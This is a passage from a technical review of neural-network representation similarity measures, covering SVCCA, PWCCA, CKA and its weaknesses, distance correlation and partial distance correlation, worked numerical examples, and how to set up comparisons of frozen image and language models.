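In another experiment, Raghu and colleagues ran SVCCA on a 512-unit layer in two convolutional networks with different random initializations, then restricted the layer to the leading directions SVCCA found. With 25 directions and no retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512 units. This is better evidence that the shared directions matter than a similarity score would be, because it tests how accurate the network is when the layer is limited to them. But they compared these directions only with sets of individual units, chosen at random or for high activation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the directions were useful because both networks had them or because they had high variance.

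Morcos and colleagues independently trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, using the same shuffled labels for all five. Both groups fitted their training data almost perfectly, but the second could do so only by memorising it. The researchers compared the networks using PWCCA, after applying a threshold to remove low-variance noise. In early layers, all pairs of networks were about equally similar. In later layers, networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. Two memorising networks were no more alike than a memorising network and one trained on correct labels.

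Unweighted CCA showed the same broad pattern, but it did not show the rise in similarity in the last two layers between networks trained on correct labels. The result also depended on which images were used for the comparison. At the output layer, memorising networks were nearly identical to each other on training images but not on test images, because they had learned the same answers for the training images without learning a common rule for new ones.

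Morcos and colleagues also varied the number of filters per layer from a quarter to seven times the standard number, training five networks of each size. Wider networks were more similar to one another. The correlation between test accuracy and PWCCA distance (1 minus PWCCA) was −0.96. They suggest that this distance, computed from training data alone, could predict test accuracy. The experiment gives limited support for this because width increased both accuracy and similarity. It doesn't show whether similarity predicts accuracy among networks of the same size.

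In another set of 200 networks of the same design, the distances formed five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Many of these networks had similar test accuracy, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the differences.

### Finding the corresponding layer

None of these studies had a known answer to check the scores against. Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test that has one. They trained ten networks with the same design from different random starts. For each layer in one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position.

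They ran the test on convolutional networks with nine layers, not counting the output layer, and on the encoders of translation transformers, which had twelve sublayers. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time for the convolutional networks and 8% for the transformers. The table shows the percentage of correct matches. For the transformers, it covers two of the four places in each sublayer where they recorded activations.

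| Measure | Convolutional network | Transformer, after the attention or feed-forward operation | Transformer, after the learned rescaling of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4 | 94.9 | 85.3 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6 | 95.3 | 87.8 |
| SVCCA | 9.9 | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 96.1 | 88.9 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 76.0 | 83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 | 95.6 |

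In the convolutional networks, linear CKA almost always matched the correct layers, while the CCA measures were close to guessing or worse. Averaging squared correlations raised SVCCA's accuracy to only 15.1%, and SVCCA did not reveal the layer structure at any truncation threshold that Kornblith and colleagues tried. The mean canonical correlation was right much less often than guessing, so it systematically scored wrong layers higher than the correct one.

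In the transformers, however, every measure did far better than chance. PWCCA and both versions of plain CCA matched layers better than linear CKA at three of the four places where activations were recorded. Linear CKA did better only at the fourth, after the learned rescaling. The well-known finding that CCA fails to match layers comes from one kind of network and does not extend to these transformers.

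Layer width is a likely reason for the difference. The convolutional networks had 16,384 activations in their first layer and 64 in their last, and the comparison used 50,000 images. Canonical correlations rise more by chance in wide layers, so a wide layer can score higher than the correct match. The transformer layers all had the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens. But the two experiments also differed in design and task, so they don't prove that width was the cause.

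### Is layer matching a fair test?

The test has a right answer that doesn't depend on any similarity measure only if layers at the same position correspond. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures, point out that this assumption needs justification. Kornblith and colleagues found a case where it would be doubtful. When they repeated the layers of a convolutional network eight times, more than half of the network had representations very similar to the last layer. Nearly identical layers have no single correct match, so a good measure might fail the test.

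The test also favours measures that respond to scale. CCA cannot distinguish two layers that differ only by an invertible linear map, and the test counts this as a failure even when we only want to know what a linear readout could extract.

The test depends only on the order of the scores, so passing it does not show that their values are meaningful. A measure could pass by detecting a layer's depth, for instance from the amount of spatial detail left in it, without detecting any learned feature. Linear CKA's success on the test is therefore good evidence that it detects something consistent across random initializations in convolutional networks, but weak evidence that a score of 0.8 means "mostly the same".

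*ReSi* adds five other kinds of test and applies 24 measures to networks for images, text and graphs. One test checks whether a measure rates layers of a single network as less similar the further apart they are. PWCCA scored a perfect 1.00 on the language model BERT but only 0.11 on the image classifier ResNet18, while CKA scored 0.96 and 0.87. Another test checks whether models that a measure rates as similar also make similar predictions. On BERT models trained from different random starts to judge film reviews, CKA scored 0.48, SVCCA 0.47 and PWCCA −0.32. The negative score means PWCCA tended to rate models as more similar when their predictions differed more.

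Klabunde and colleagues found that, across all the tests, CCA measures generally did worse than measures based on similarities between inputs. CKA, one of these similarity-based measures, ranked first for language models but eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models.

### The weaknesses of CKA

Because linear CKA gives so much weight to directions with high variance, a small part of the data can control it. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed a simple change that shows this. They copied a representation and moved some of its points a long way in one direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches a fixed limit, which is usually low. If only one point of average length moves, the limit is

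√d / (n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs and d is the effective number of dimensions (the participation ratio, which equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance). With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 100, CKA falls to about 0.001, even though 9,999 points have not moved.

This change barely affects plain CCA. Moving some points in one direction changes the activations only along that direction, so in a layer of 500 units at least 499 canonical correlations remain at 1. It can affect SVCCA more, because moving the points far enough can make a single direction account for 99% of the variance.

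Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the last hidden layer's representations of 10,000 images and moved those of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still classify both with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only at much larger distances.

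They then retrained a network to produce whatever CKA scores they wanted between its layers while keeping its outputs almost the same. Making all layers look alike, or all look different, lowered accuracy only from 85.9% to about 85.5%. They could also make the table of scores resemble a Christmas tree. When they raised the similarity of all layers, the network moved part of one class away from the rest, although it was not explicitly trained to do so.

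High CKA can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. CKA was fairly high in the early layers, but linear classifiers trained on those layers indicated that the features were not equally useful. The filters also looked completely different, though this is weak evidence because different filters can span the same subspace. Kornblith and colleagues, however, found much lower CKA between trained and untrained networks than between trained ones. A high score in an early layer should therefore be compared with scores for untrained networks of the same design.

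Davari and colleagues say they don't want to discredit CKA, and that the changes they studied may never arise in many applications. Retraining a network to distort its CKA scores is unusual, but distant points also occur without such interference. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used linear CKA because it had succeeded at matching layers. According to Davari and colleagues, that paper found large blocks of similar layers in very wide or deep networks, and later research traced the blocks to a few dominant data points.

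CKA also depends on the exact sizes of distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that applying the same increasing function to every distance can change CKA, even though the order of the distances stays the same. Two models can therefore have the same nearest neighbors for every input and still get a low CKA.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Google's reference code for both CCA variants, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), has been read-only since January 2023, but researchers still use the methods. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), which studies whether models really forget data that developers try to remove, states that CKA has largely replaced SVCCA for comparing networks with different random starts. It reports both measures, and they show similar patterns across layers, although SVCCA is lower in the last two layers for a model retrained from scratch.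 It prefers CKA partly because CKA shows stronger similarity between retrained models, which is a good reason only if those models really are that similar.

Researchers still use SVCCA on language models, but in versions that are hard to compare. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) keeps 90% of the variance and reports the first canonical correlation as its main result, with the mean as a second figure. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) mentions a 99% threshold but replaces the mean with a sum of Fisher z-transformed correlations. The transformation gives more weight to correlations near 1, and the sum can grow with the number of retained directions.

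Speech researchers commonly use PWCCA, often to compare a network's layers with known properties of the sound rather than with another network. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) finds no consensus on the best CCA variant and uses PWCCA because it has no extra settings. However, researchers may still choose a cutoff before applying it. *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (2026) reduces each layer of a speech model from 1,536 dimensions to 50 principal components before comparing it with 17 acoustic features.

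The name PWCCA does not always refer to the same formula either. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) weights each correlation by the sum of the absolute values of the canonical variate, not by the variate's inner products with the units. Canonical variates normally all have the same variance, so these weights are nearly equal. In the example X = (s, 10u), Y = (10v, s), this formula would give about 0.5 instead of 0.09. The higher score is close to the unweighted mean, which PWCCA was meant to improve on.

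Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity it measures. They suggest the orthogonal Procrustes distance as one alternative. It rotates one representation onto the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt found in 2021 that this distance consistently did better than PWCCA and linear CKA in their tests. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) merges the results of several measures into a single table of similarities between models. Merging makes the result depend less on the faults of any one measure, but makes it harder to tell whether two models share a subspace, a geometry or something else.

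## How does distance correlation compare two representations?

Canonical correlation analysis misses any relation that weighted sums of units cannot express, such as the earlier example of a signed difference in brightness and its size. Distance correlation (dCor) can detect such a relation. It compares the distances between inputs in one model with the distances between the same inputs in the other, without fitting weights or matching units. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced dCor as a measure of dependence between two vectors whose dimensions can differ, so the layers can have different widths.

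### From two tables of distances to one number

The calculation has five steps:

1. Compute the Euclidean distance aᵢⱼ between rows i and j of X, for every pair of inputs. Do the same for Y to get bᵢⱼ.
2. Double-centre each table. From every entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. The results are A and B, whose rows and columns all sum to zero.
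3. Multiply A and B entry by entry and average the n² products. This average is the squared distance covariance, dCov²(X, Y).
4. Normalise it by the same quantity computed for each model with itself:

   dCor² = dCov²(X, Y) / √(dCov²(X, X) · dCov²(Y, Y))

5. Take the square root.

If one model gives every input the same representation, the denominator is zero and dCor is 0 by definition.

Suppose one model has a single unit with activations x = (−1, 0, 1) on three inputs, and the other has a unit that computes the square of x, giving y = (1, 0, 1). The Pearson correlation between x and y is exactly 0.

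| Pair of inputs | Distance in x | After centring | Distance in y | After centring | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | −10/9 | 0 | −2/9 | 20/81 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | −4/9 | 0 | −8/9 | 32/81 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | −10/9 | 0 | −2/9 | 20/81 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/9 | 1 | 4/9 | 8/81 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 8/9 | 0 | −2/9 | −16/81 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2/9 | 1 | 4/9 | 8/81 |

The last three rows count twice, because each pair appears twice in the full table. The nine products add up to 72/81, so their average is 8/81. The same calculation gives 40/81 for x with itself and 16/81 for y with itself. Squared dCor is therefore 8/√(40 × 16), or about 0.32, and dCor is about 0.56.

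Double centring makes a large difference here. Correlating the two lists of distances, (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 1), directly, as Laakso and Cottrell's method does, would give −1, because the two inputs farthest apart in x coincide in y.

This example illustrates the arithmetic, but three points are too few to support any inference. For example, reordering y to (1, 1, 0) raises dCor to 0.89, even though the new pairing is arbitrary.

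### Zero means independence

For a whole population of inputs, the definition uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a random vector is the average of a complex wave evaluated at that vector, for every possible frequency, and it determines the vector's distribution completely. If X and Y are independent, their joint characteristic function equals the product of their separate ones at every pair of frequencies. The squared distance covariance adds up the squared gap between the two, over all frequencies:

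dCov²(X, Y) = ∫ |f_XY(t, s) − f_X(t) f_Y(s)|² w(t, s) dt ds

Here p and q are the numbers of units, and the weight w(t, s) is proportional to 1/(|t|^(1+p) |s|^(1+q)). Székely and colleagues explain that if the weight had a finite total, the coefficient would approach the squared Pearson correlation as the variables were scaled down, so it could be arbitrarily close to zero for variables that are dependent but uncorrelated. Their weight has an infinite total, which avoids this problem and makes the coefficient independent of scale. They also prove that the averaged products in step 3 exactly equal this integral when the sample's characteristic functions replace the population's.

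Their main theorem is that dCor is zero if and only if X and Y are independent, provided that X and Y have finite first moments, meaning that the average length of each vector is finite. This condition always holds when the inputs come from a fixed collection of photographs or texts. For distributions that violate it, they suggest raising the distances to a power below 1.

Pearson correlation and CCA have no such guarantee, as the three-point example shows. In one simulation, Székely and colleagues drew a vector of five independent normal variables and formed a second vector from the logarithm of each variable's square. With 25 to 100 observations, a test based on distance covariance detected the dependence well, while none of three classical tests did. When the dependence was linear and the data normal, the distance test was nearly as powerful as the best classical test.

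The theorem applies to the population value. With finite data, dCor is normally above zero even for unrelated representations. A population value above zero shows only that the representations are dependent, which is the weakest of the four claims about shared structure.

### One means the same shape

The top of the scale has a much stricter meaning. Székely and colleagues prove that if dCor equals 1 in a sample, then

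Y = a + bXC

for some vector a, nonzero number b and orthogonal matrix C. In other words, one representation is a shifted, uniformly scaled and rotated (or reflected) copy of the other. If the layers differ in width, the extra dimensions of the wider one must be empty. The proof is short. A score of 1 requires the two centred tables to be proportional. After rescaling one model, the original distances can then differ only by amounts attached to individual inputs, aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ + dᵢ + dⱼ. Every input is at distance zero from itself in both models, so each dᵢ must be zero and all the distances agree.

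Several papers misstate what a distance correlation of 1 means. *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation* (2024) says the value is 1 when the vectors are dependent, but in the three-point example y = x² depends completely on x and dCor is 0.56. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Its appendix takes a value near 1 to mean that one representation is a monotonic function of the other. But if x = 1, 2, …, 10 and y = 10ˣ, y always rises with x and dCor is only 0.61, because nearly all the distance in y separates the last point from the rest. *Data Compression and Inference in Cosmology with Self-Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) says that 1 indicates a linear relationship, which is right for two single variables but too broad for vectors. Stretching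 a square tenfold along one side is a linear map, but dCor between the square's four corners and the rectangle's is 0.85, even though all their canonical correlations are 1.

A dCor of 0 therefore means that two representations are independent, while a dCor of 1 means that they share the same geometry. Values in between can arise from different kinds of relation. The exact but curved relation above gave 0.56, and two normal variables with a noisy linear relation, at a Pearson correlation of 0.61, have the same dCor.

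Distance correlation also depends on how much variance the shared directions carry. The earlier models X = (s, 10u) and Y = (10v, s) share only the weak direction s. Suppose s, u and v are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The table gives rounded population values for this pair and for the pair in which s is the strong direction.

| Score | X = (s, 10u), Y = (10v, s) | X = (10s, u), Y = (v, 10s) |
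|---|---|---|
| dCor | 0.05 | 0.997 |
| Squared dCor | 0.003 | 0.995 |
| Linear CKA | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| dCor after equalising all directions | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A shared direction that holds 1% of the variance has little effect on dCor or linear CKA. CCA gives these two pairs of models the same score, while dCor puts them near opposite ends of the scale. This contradicts the claim in *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning* (Zhen, Meng and colleagues, 2022) that CCA and distance correlation are mostly interchangeable in "shallow settings".

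The fourth row uses a variant of dCor, proposed by Székely and colleagues, that invertible linear maps don't change. It first transforms each representation so that all directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1, then computes dCor. Like CCA, the variant is unreliable for wide layers. If both layers have n − 1 independent columns after centring, the transformation puts all n inputs at equal distances from one another in both models, so the score is 1 regardless of what the networks have learned.

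### Squared and unsquared values

For two normal variables, Székely and colleagues derive an exact formula for squared dCor from the Pearson correlation ρ:

dCor² = (ρ arcsin ρ + √(1 − ρ²) − ρ arcsin(ρ/2) − √(4 − ρ²) + 1) / (1 + π/3 − √3)

| Pearson correlation | dCor | Squared dCor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

For two jointly normal variables, dCor is between 89% and 100% of the absolute Pearson correlation, so anyone used to ordinary correlations can easily interpret the unsquared value. The squared value is much lower in the middle of the range.

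Some papers report distance correlation and others report its square. Székely and colleagues use the name "distance correlation" only for the square root. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) defines the squared version and labels it as squared. Edamadaka and colleagues omit the final square root from their formula but still call the result dCor. A reader who compares 0.45 in one paper with 0.21 in another could see a large difference when only the square root differs.

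### Distance correlation as a form of CKA

Squared dCor has the same form as CKA. *Training the Untrainable* (2024) writes CKA as

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where K and L are the two models' tables of similarities, and HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is the sum of their entry-by-entry products after centring. Distance covariance does the same with distances.

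Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that the connection is exact. Their proof turns a distance into a similarity (a kernel) with the help of any fixed reference point z₀:

k(z, z′) = ½ (‖z − z₀‖ + ‖z′ − z₀‖ − ‖z − z′‖)

Double centring removes the first two terms because each involves only one of the two inputs. This leaves −½ times the centred distance, so the choice of z₀ makes no difference. In the three-point example with z₀ = 0, the first input's similarity to itself is 1. Centring changes this to 5/9, which is −½ times the −10/9 in the table above.

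Each centred table of distances is therefore −2 times a centred table of similarities. Multiplying two such tables gives a factor of 4, so the squared distance covariance is four times the kernel criterion. (Sejdinovic and colleagues define HSIC as the square root of the quantity in the CKA formula, so they write the criterion as HSIC².) The 4 cancels because it occurs in both the numerator and the denominator of dCor², so dCor² is equal to CKA with this kernel.

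Linear CKA belongs to the same family. Sejdinovic and colleagues allow the distances in the kernel to be raised to any power above 0 and up to 2. With a power of 2 and z₀ = 0, the kernel becomes ½(‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − ‖z − z′‖²), which is the dot product of z and z′. If we square every distance in step 1 and omit the final square root, the five steps therefore give linear CKA.

Squaring the distances gives large ones more weight, which explains why the weak shared direction scored 0.0001 with linear CKA and 0.003 with squared dCor. The independence theorem, which Székely and colleagues can extend to any power of the distances between 0 and 2, fails when the power is 2. For single variables, the coefficient then reduces to the absolute Pearson correlation, so linear CKA between x and x² in the three-point example is 0.

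Studies such as *From Layers to Networks* (2026) review CKA and distance correlation side by side as two similarity measures. When the two measures agree about a pair of models, the second score adds little evidence to the first, because both compare centred tables that weight strong directions heavily. The plain distance is also only one option, and Sejdinovic and colleagues found that other kernels in the family can give more sensitive tests of dependence.

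### Removing what a third representation explains

Two models may be related only because both encode something simple, such as brightness. Partial distance correlation measures the relation between X and Y that remains after controlling for a third representation, Z.

The usual way to control for Z with ordinary correlation is to predict X and Y from Z by regression and correlate the residuals. Székely and Rizzo (2013) explain in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* that this does not carry over to distance correlation, because the residuals are uncorrelated with Z but usually still depend on it, and distance correlation detects dependence of any kind.

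To compare X and Y while controlling for Z, Székely and Rizzo subtract tables of distances. They treat each centred table as one long vector, remove from X's table the part parallel to Z's table, do the same for Y, and take the cosine of the angle between the two remainders. The difference of two double-centred tables usually isn't the double-centred distance table of any set of points, so they changed the centring. Their version, U-centring, sets the diagonal to zero and divides the row and column sums by n − 2 instead of n. They prove that every remainder is then the U-centred distance table of some set of n points in at most n − 2 dimensions. U-centring also gives an unbiased estimate of the squared distance covariance.

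The result has the same form as ordinary partial correlation:

R(X, Y; Z) = (R_XY − R_XZ R_YZ) / (√(1 − R_XZ²) √(1 − R_YZ²))

Each R on the right is the U-centred version of squared dCor, so partial distance correlation is on the squared scale too. It can range from −1 to 1.

Partial distance correlation can be nonzero when X and Y are independent given Z, and it can be zero when they are not. Székely and Rizzo show the first case with three independent standard normal variables. X is the first plus the third, Y is the second plus the third, and Z is the third. X and Y are independent given Z, but squared dCor is 0.2062 between X and Y and 0.4319 between each of them and Z, so the partial value is (0.2062 − 0.4319²)/(1 − 0.4319²), or 0.024. For the second case, they construct normal variables whose partial distance correlation is exactly zero although their ordinary partial correlation is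 −0.025, so some dependence remains. These discrepancies are small, but they matter when the measured values are also small.

### What does one vision network hold beyond another?

Zhen and colleagues used partial distance correlation to compare pairs of trained image classifiers. They took each network's representation at the last layer before the classifier, on validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in labelled classes. To represent the correct answers, they used the vectors that the language model BERT produces for the class names, because a plain code for each class would make "cat" as different from "dog" as from "airplane". They measured how closely each network's representation matched the BERT vectors, before and after controlling for the other network's representation, and averaged the scores over small batches of images.

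The table shows five of the fourteen comparisons. ViT is a vision transformer, and the ResNets are residual networks with 18, 50 or 152 layers.

| First network (accuracy) | Second network (accuracy) | First with class names | Second with class names | First, second removed | Second, first removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (84.4%) | ResNet-18 (69.8%) | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| ViT (84.4%) | ResNet-50 (79.0%) | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
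| ViT (84.4%) | ResNet-152 (82.5%) | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| Large ViT (85.7%) | ViT (84.4%) | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-152 (82.5%) | ResNet-50 (79.0%) | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.003 | 0.030 |

Removing ResNet-18 from ViT leaves most of ViT's match with the class names, 0.035 out of 0.042. Removing ViT from ResNet-18 leaves 0.007 of ResNet-18's 0.025. Zhen and colleagues conclude that the vision transformers contain the most information about the classes. ResNet-152 is more accurate than ResNet-50 but matches the class names less well, and removing ResNet-50 leaves almost none of that match. The researchers suggest that the deeper network may concentrate on local structure and so capture less linguistic information.

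The asymmetry between ViT and ResNet-18 is large enough to take seriously, but it measures something narrower than "information". A network that separated all the classes perfectly but arranged them by shape or background would score low, because BERT arranges the class names by meaning. All the scores are also small, and the table has no scores for shuffled class names to show how much of 0.04 is chance. ViT's match with the class names varies between 0.042 and 0.044 across comparisons, so differences of 0.002 mean little. A remainder of 0.003 is too close to zero to interpret, especially since partial distance correlation can be slightly off zero when nothing is left.

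It is also unclear whether the reported numbers are dCor or squared dCor. Zhen and colleagues' column headings use the symbol for squared dCor, but their formula for the batch average contains dCor. The numbers fit the partial formula well if they are squared values. For ViT and ResNet-18, the formula then gives a score of roughly 0.45 between the two networks, about ten times as high as either network's score with the class names.

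In a simpler experiment, the same researchers applied ordinary distance correlation to every pair of layers in a 63-layer ViT and three ResNets, without further training. The first sixth of the layers were highly similar across the two designs, and the last few were the least similar. The researchers present this as evidence that distance correlation is a reasonable alternative to CKA, which an earlier study had used for the same comparison. The two measures are closely related, so we would expect them to show similar patterns.

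They also used distance correlation to change networks, which is a better test of whether it measures something important. They trained one classifier normally, then trained a second with a penalty on the distance correlation between the two networks' last hidden layers. They then tested the second network on adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations designed to fool the first. With ResNet-18 networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, under one strong attack, the penalised network classified 59.3% of these images correctly, compared with 49.4% for a second network trained without the penalty. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.1% to 87.6%. With ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the gain under the same attack was only about one percentage point. Some of what distance correlation detects is therefore related to weaknesses that the two networks share, but how strongly depends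 heavily on the network and the data.

### Computing cost

Computing dCor directly takes time proportional to n²p, because it requires the distance between every pair of inputs across all p units. It also requires storing a table of n² distances for each model. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each table has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes at the usual eight bytes per number. CCA's matrices of products between units do not grow with the number of inputs.

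For single variables, Huo and Székely (2014), in *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance*, gave a much faster algorithm, whose time grows as n log n. It does not apply directly to a layer with many units. For that case, *A fast algorithm for computing distance correlation* (2018), which gives another method for single variables, recommends random projections. This means projecting each representation onto a random direction, running the fast algorithm on the two resulting lists of numbers, and averaging the results over many directions. It works because the average projected distance between two points is proportional to their true distance. According to *NoPeek* (2020), K projections take time proportional to nK log n, and the memory needed grows only with the larger of n and K. The result is an estimate whose accuracy depends on K.

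Zhen and colleagues split the inputs into batches of m and average the scores. Each batch needs only an m-by-m table, which reduces the total time from n²p to nmp. In their training experiment, the distance correlation penalty increased training time by about 20%. Ordinary dCor tends to be higher in small samples, so two studies that use different batch sizes can report different values for the same pair of models.

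## How is a comparison of frozen models set up?

CCA and distance correlation both start from two activation matrices. The many choices researchers make when producing those matrices can change the score as much as the formula does.

Two recent studies illustrate the choices. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Yoon, Yue and Kim, 2025) compares image models, which were given photographs, with language models, which were given captions. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* compares how 23 language models from four families represent sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

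### What freezing secures

A frozen model's weights stay fixed during the comparison, so any relation between the two models' activations was already there. Freezing also means switching off random parts of training, such as dropout, which sets some units to zero, so that an input always produces the same activations.

A high score can still be misleading. CCA can match any two networks perfectly when layers are wide and inputs are few. The models may also share training data, or one may have started from the other's weights.

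Other methods train the models, or small networks attached to them, to make their representations more similar. Yoon and colleagues' main method, the Joint Autoencoder Modulator (JAM), leaves both models frozen but adds an autoencoder to each, which compresses the model's representations and then reconstructs them. JAM trains the two autoencoders together so that the compressed versions of a photograph and its caption move close together and those of mismatched pairs move apart. With the language model Gemma 2 and the image model DINOv2, JAM ranked the correct caption above a subtly wrong one in 80% to 96% of test cases, depending on the type of error, compared with 50% for guessing.

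This result shows how much agreement training can produce between two frozen models, rather than how much they had at the start. Some of the success may not involve the photographs, because the subtly wrong captions in the training data were never correct for any photograph, so the text side could have learned to recognise typical errors. When training left out these captions, accuracy was only 57% to 65%. CCA also fits maps between the models, but it is limited to weighted sums and learns only from which rows belong together.

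### Choosing the checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Two checkpoints that look like separate models can have a common origin. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, the mean canonical correlation between activations was 0.75 for base models paired with their instruction-tuned versions, 0.63 for pairs within a family and 0.48 for pairs from different families. Instruction tuning starts from the base model's weights, so much of the 0.75 correlation is probably inherited. The pairs from different families are better evidence that separate training leads to similar representations, although these models may have been trained on much of the same text.

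Comparing a single pair of models gives a number with no baseline. In *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*, Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020) solved this by training several networks for each condition. The networks controlled virtual robots that had to find one of two sets of objects in a simulated building. The PWCCA distance between networks with different targets was about the same as between networks with the same targets but different random starts, so PWCCA detected no effect of the targets on the visual representation.

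Untrained networks are also a useful comparison, as they were for CKA in early layers. Wijmans and colleagues gave the visual part of each network about 80% of the parameters, because otherwise the network could do the task with a visual part that stayed random.

### Choosing the inputs

The inputs determine which kinds of agreement a score can detect. Yoon and colleagues used a collection of photographs that each come with a correct caption and one that is wrong in a single detail, such as an object or its colour. They reduced each model's representations to 50 principal components and reported the first canonical correlation:

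| Pairs | First canonical correlation |
|---|---|
| Photographs with correct captions | 0.89–0.95 |
| Photographs with subtly wrong captions | 0.89–0.95 |
| White-noise images with captions, or photographs with sentences from *The Great Gatsby* | 0.47–0.51 |

The wrong captions score as high as the correct ones because they still describe roughly the right scene. If most photographs show different subjects, changing the colour of a ball in one caption hardly affects how the captions vary across the collection. The scores are good evidence that the models share information about the general subject of a photograph, but they cannot show whether they also share information about details. Testing this for colour would require many scenes that differ mainly in colour.

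The last row also shows that a correlation of about 0.5 is not evidence of agreement in this setting. Yoon and colleagues do not mention scoring these correlations on held-out pairs.

### Pairing the rows

Two image models can be given the same photograph, so their rows are easy to pair. An image model and a language model need different inputs that describe the same thing, like a photograph and its caption. Information found in only one input, such as lighting that the caption omits, reduces how closely the two models' representations can match.

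Different language models' tokenizers may divide the same text differently. One might treat "unbelievable" as a single token and another as three, so the seventh token in one model need not correspond to the seventh in another. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* therefore uses character positions to locate the same passage in every model. A language model tried to copy out the exact passage that agreed or disagreed with the user in each of 6,960 responses, and succeeded for 6,678. Each of the 23 tokenizers provides the character positions where its tokens begin and end, and every token that overlaps the passage by at least one character counts as part of it. Averaging the activations over those tokens gives one row per response in every model.

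The text around the passage still differed between models, because those with a chat format received the conversation in that format and the others received it as a plain question and answer. This difference can change the activations for reasons unrelated to what the models learned.

Row order also needs checking. The pipeline loaded the responses for all models from one list, so errors are unlikely, but the later check compared only the labels "sycophantic" and "truthful". It would have missed rows in the wrong order within either group. CCA could still give a high score then, because the difference between the groups would remain. Storing an identifier with every row avoids the problem.

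### Choosing layers and units

Researchers often compare layers near the end of each network. Yoon and colleagues used the next-to-last layer of each language model and, for DINOv2, an extra position that summarises the whole image. A low score for one pair of layers does not rule out agreement between other layers. But searching all pairs and reporting the best one raises the score by chance, so choosing the layers in advance is better, for example at the same fraction of each network's depth.

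*Rewriting or Reweighting?* instead selected individual units from all layers. For each model, it trained a classifier to detect sycophantic passages and kept the 42 to 101 units that counted towards a positive answer. The first canonical correlation between the activations of these units averaged 0.94, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.52. Some agreement is built into this design because the same labels guided the selection in every model. The result supports a shared direction related to sycophancy, but not the broader claim that whole layers share a subspace.

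As a control, the study repeated the analysis with the same number of random units, and the mean correlation fell to 0.22. The first correlation for these units is 0.37 in the main results but 0.67 in the appendix. Unrelated random data of this size would give at most about 0.24, so a value of 0.67 would mean that even random units share a strong direction, perhaps the topic or length of the passage. A value of 0.37 would leave much less correlation to explain.

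### Pooling tokens and image positions

Pooling combines the activations at several positions into one row, usually by averaging. In the following invented example, two models each have one unit and read three texts of two tokens:

| Text | Model A, token by token | Model B, token by token | Average in A | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2 | 2 |
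| 3 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 3 | 3 |

The correlation between the averages is 1, but the correlation across the six individual tokens is −0.2. Both models have high average activations on the same texts, but the high activations occur in different places within those texts. A pooled score can therefore support a claim about whole texts but not about individual tokens.

Convolutional image models raise the same question, because each filter responds at many positions. Suppose 10,000 images pass through a layer with 64 filters and an 8-by-8 grid of positions. There are three common ways to build the activation matrix:

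| Each row stands for | Rows | Columns | What happens to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, with every position kept separate | 10,000 | 4,096 | Each position has its own columns |
| One position in one image | 640,000 | 64 | Positions must correspond across models |
| One image, averaged over positions | 10,000 | 64 | Position is lost |

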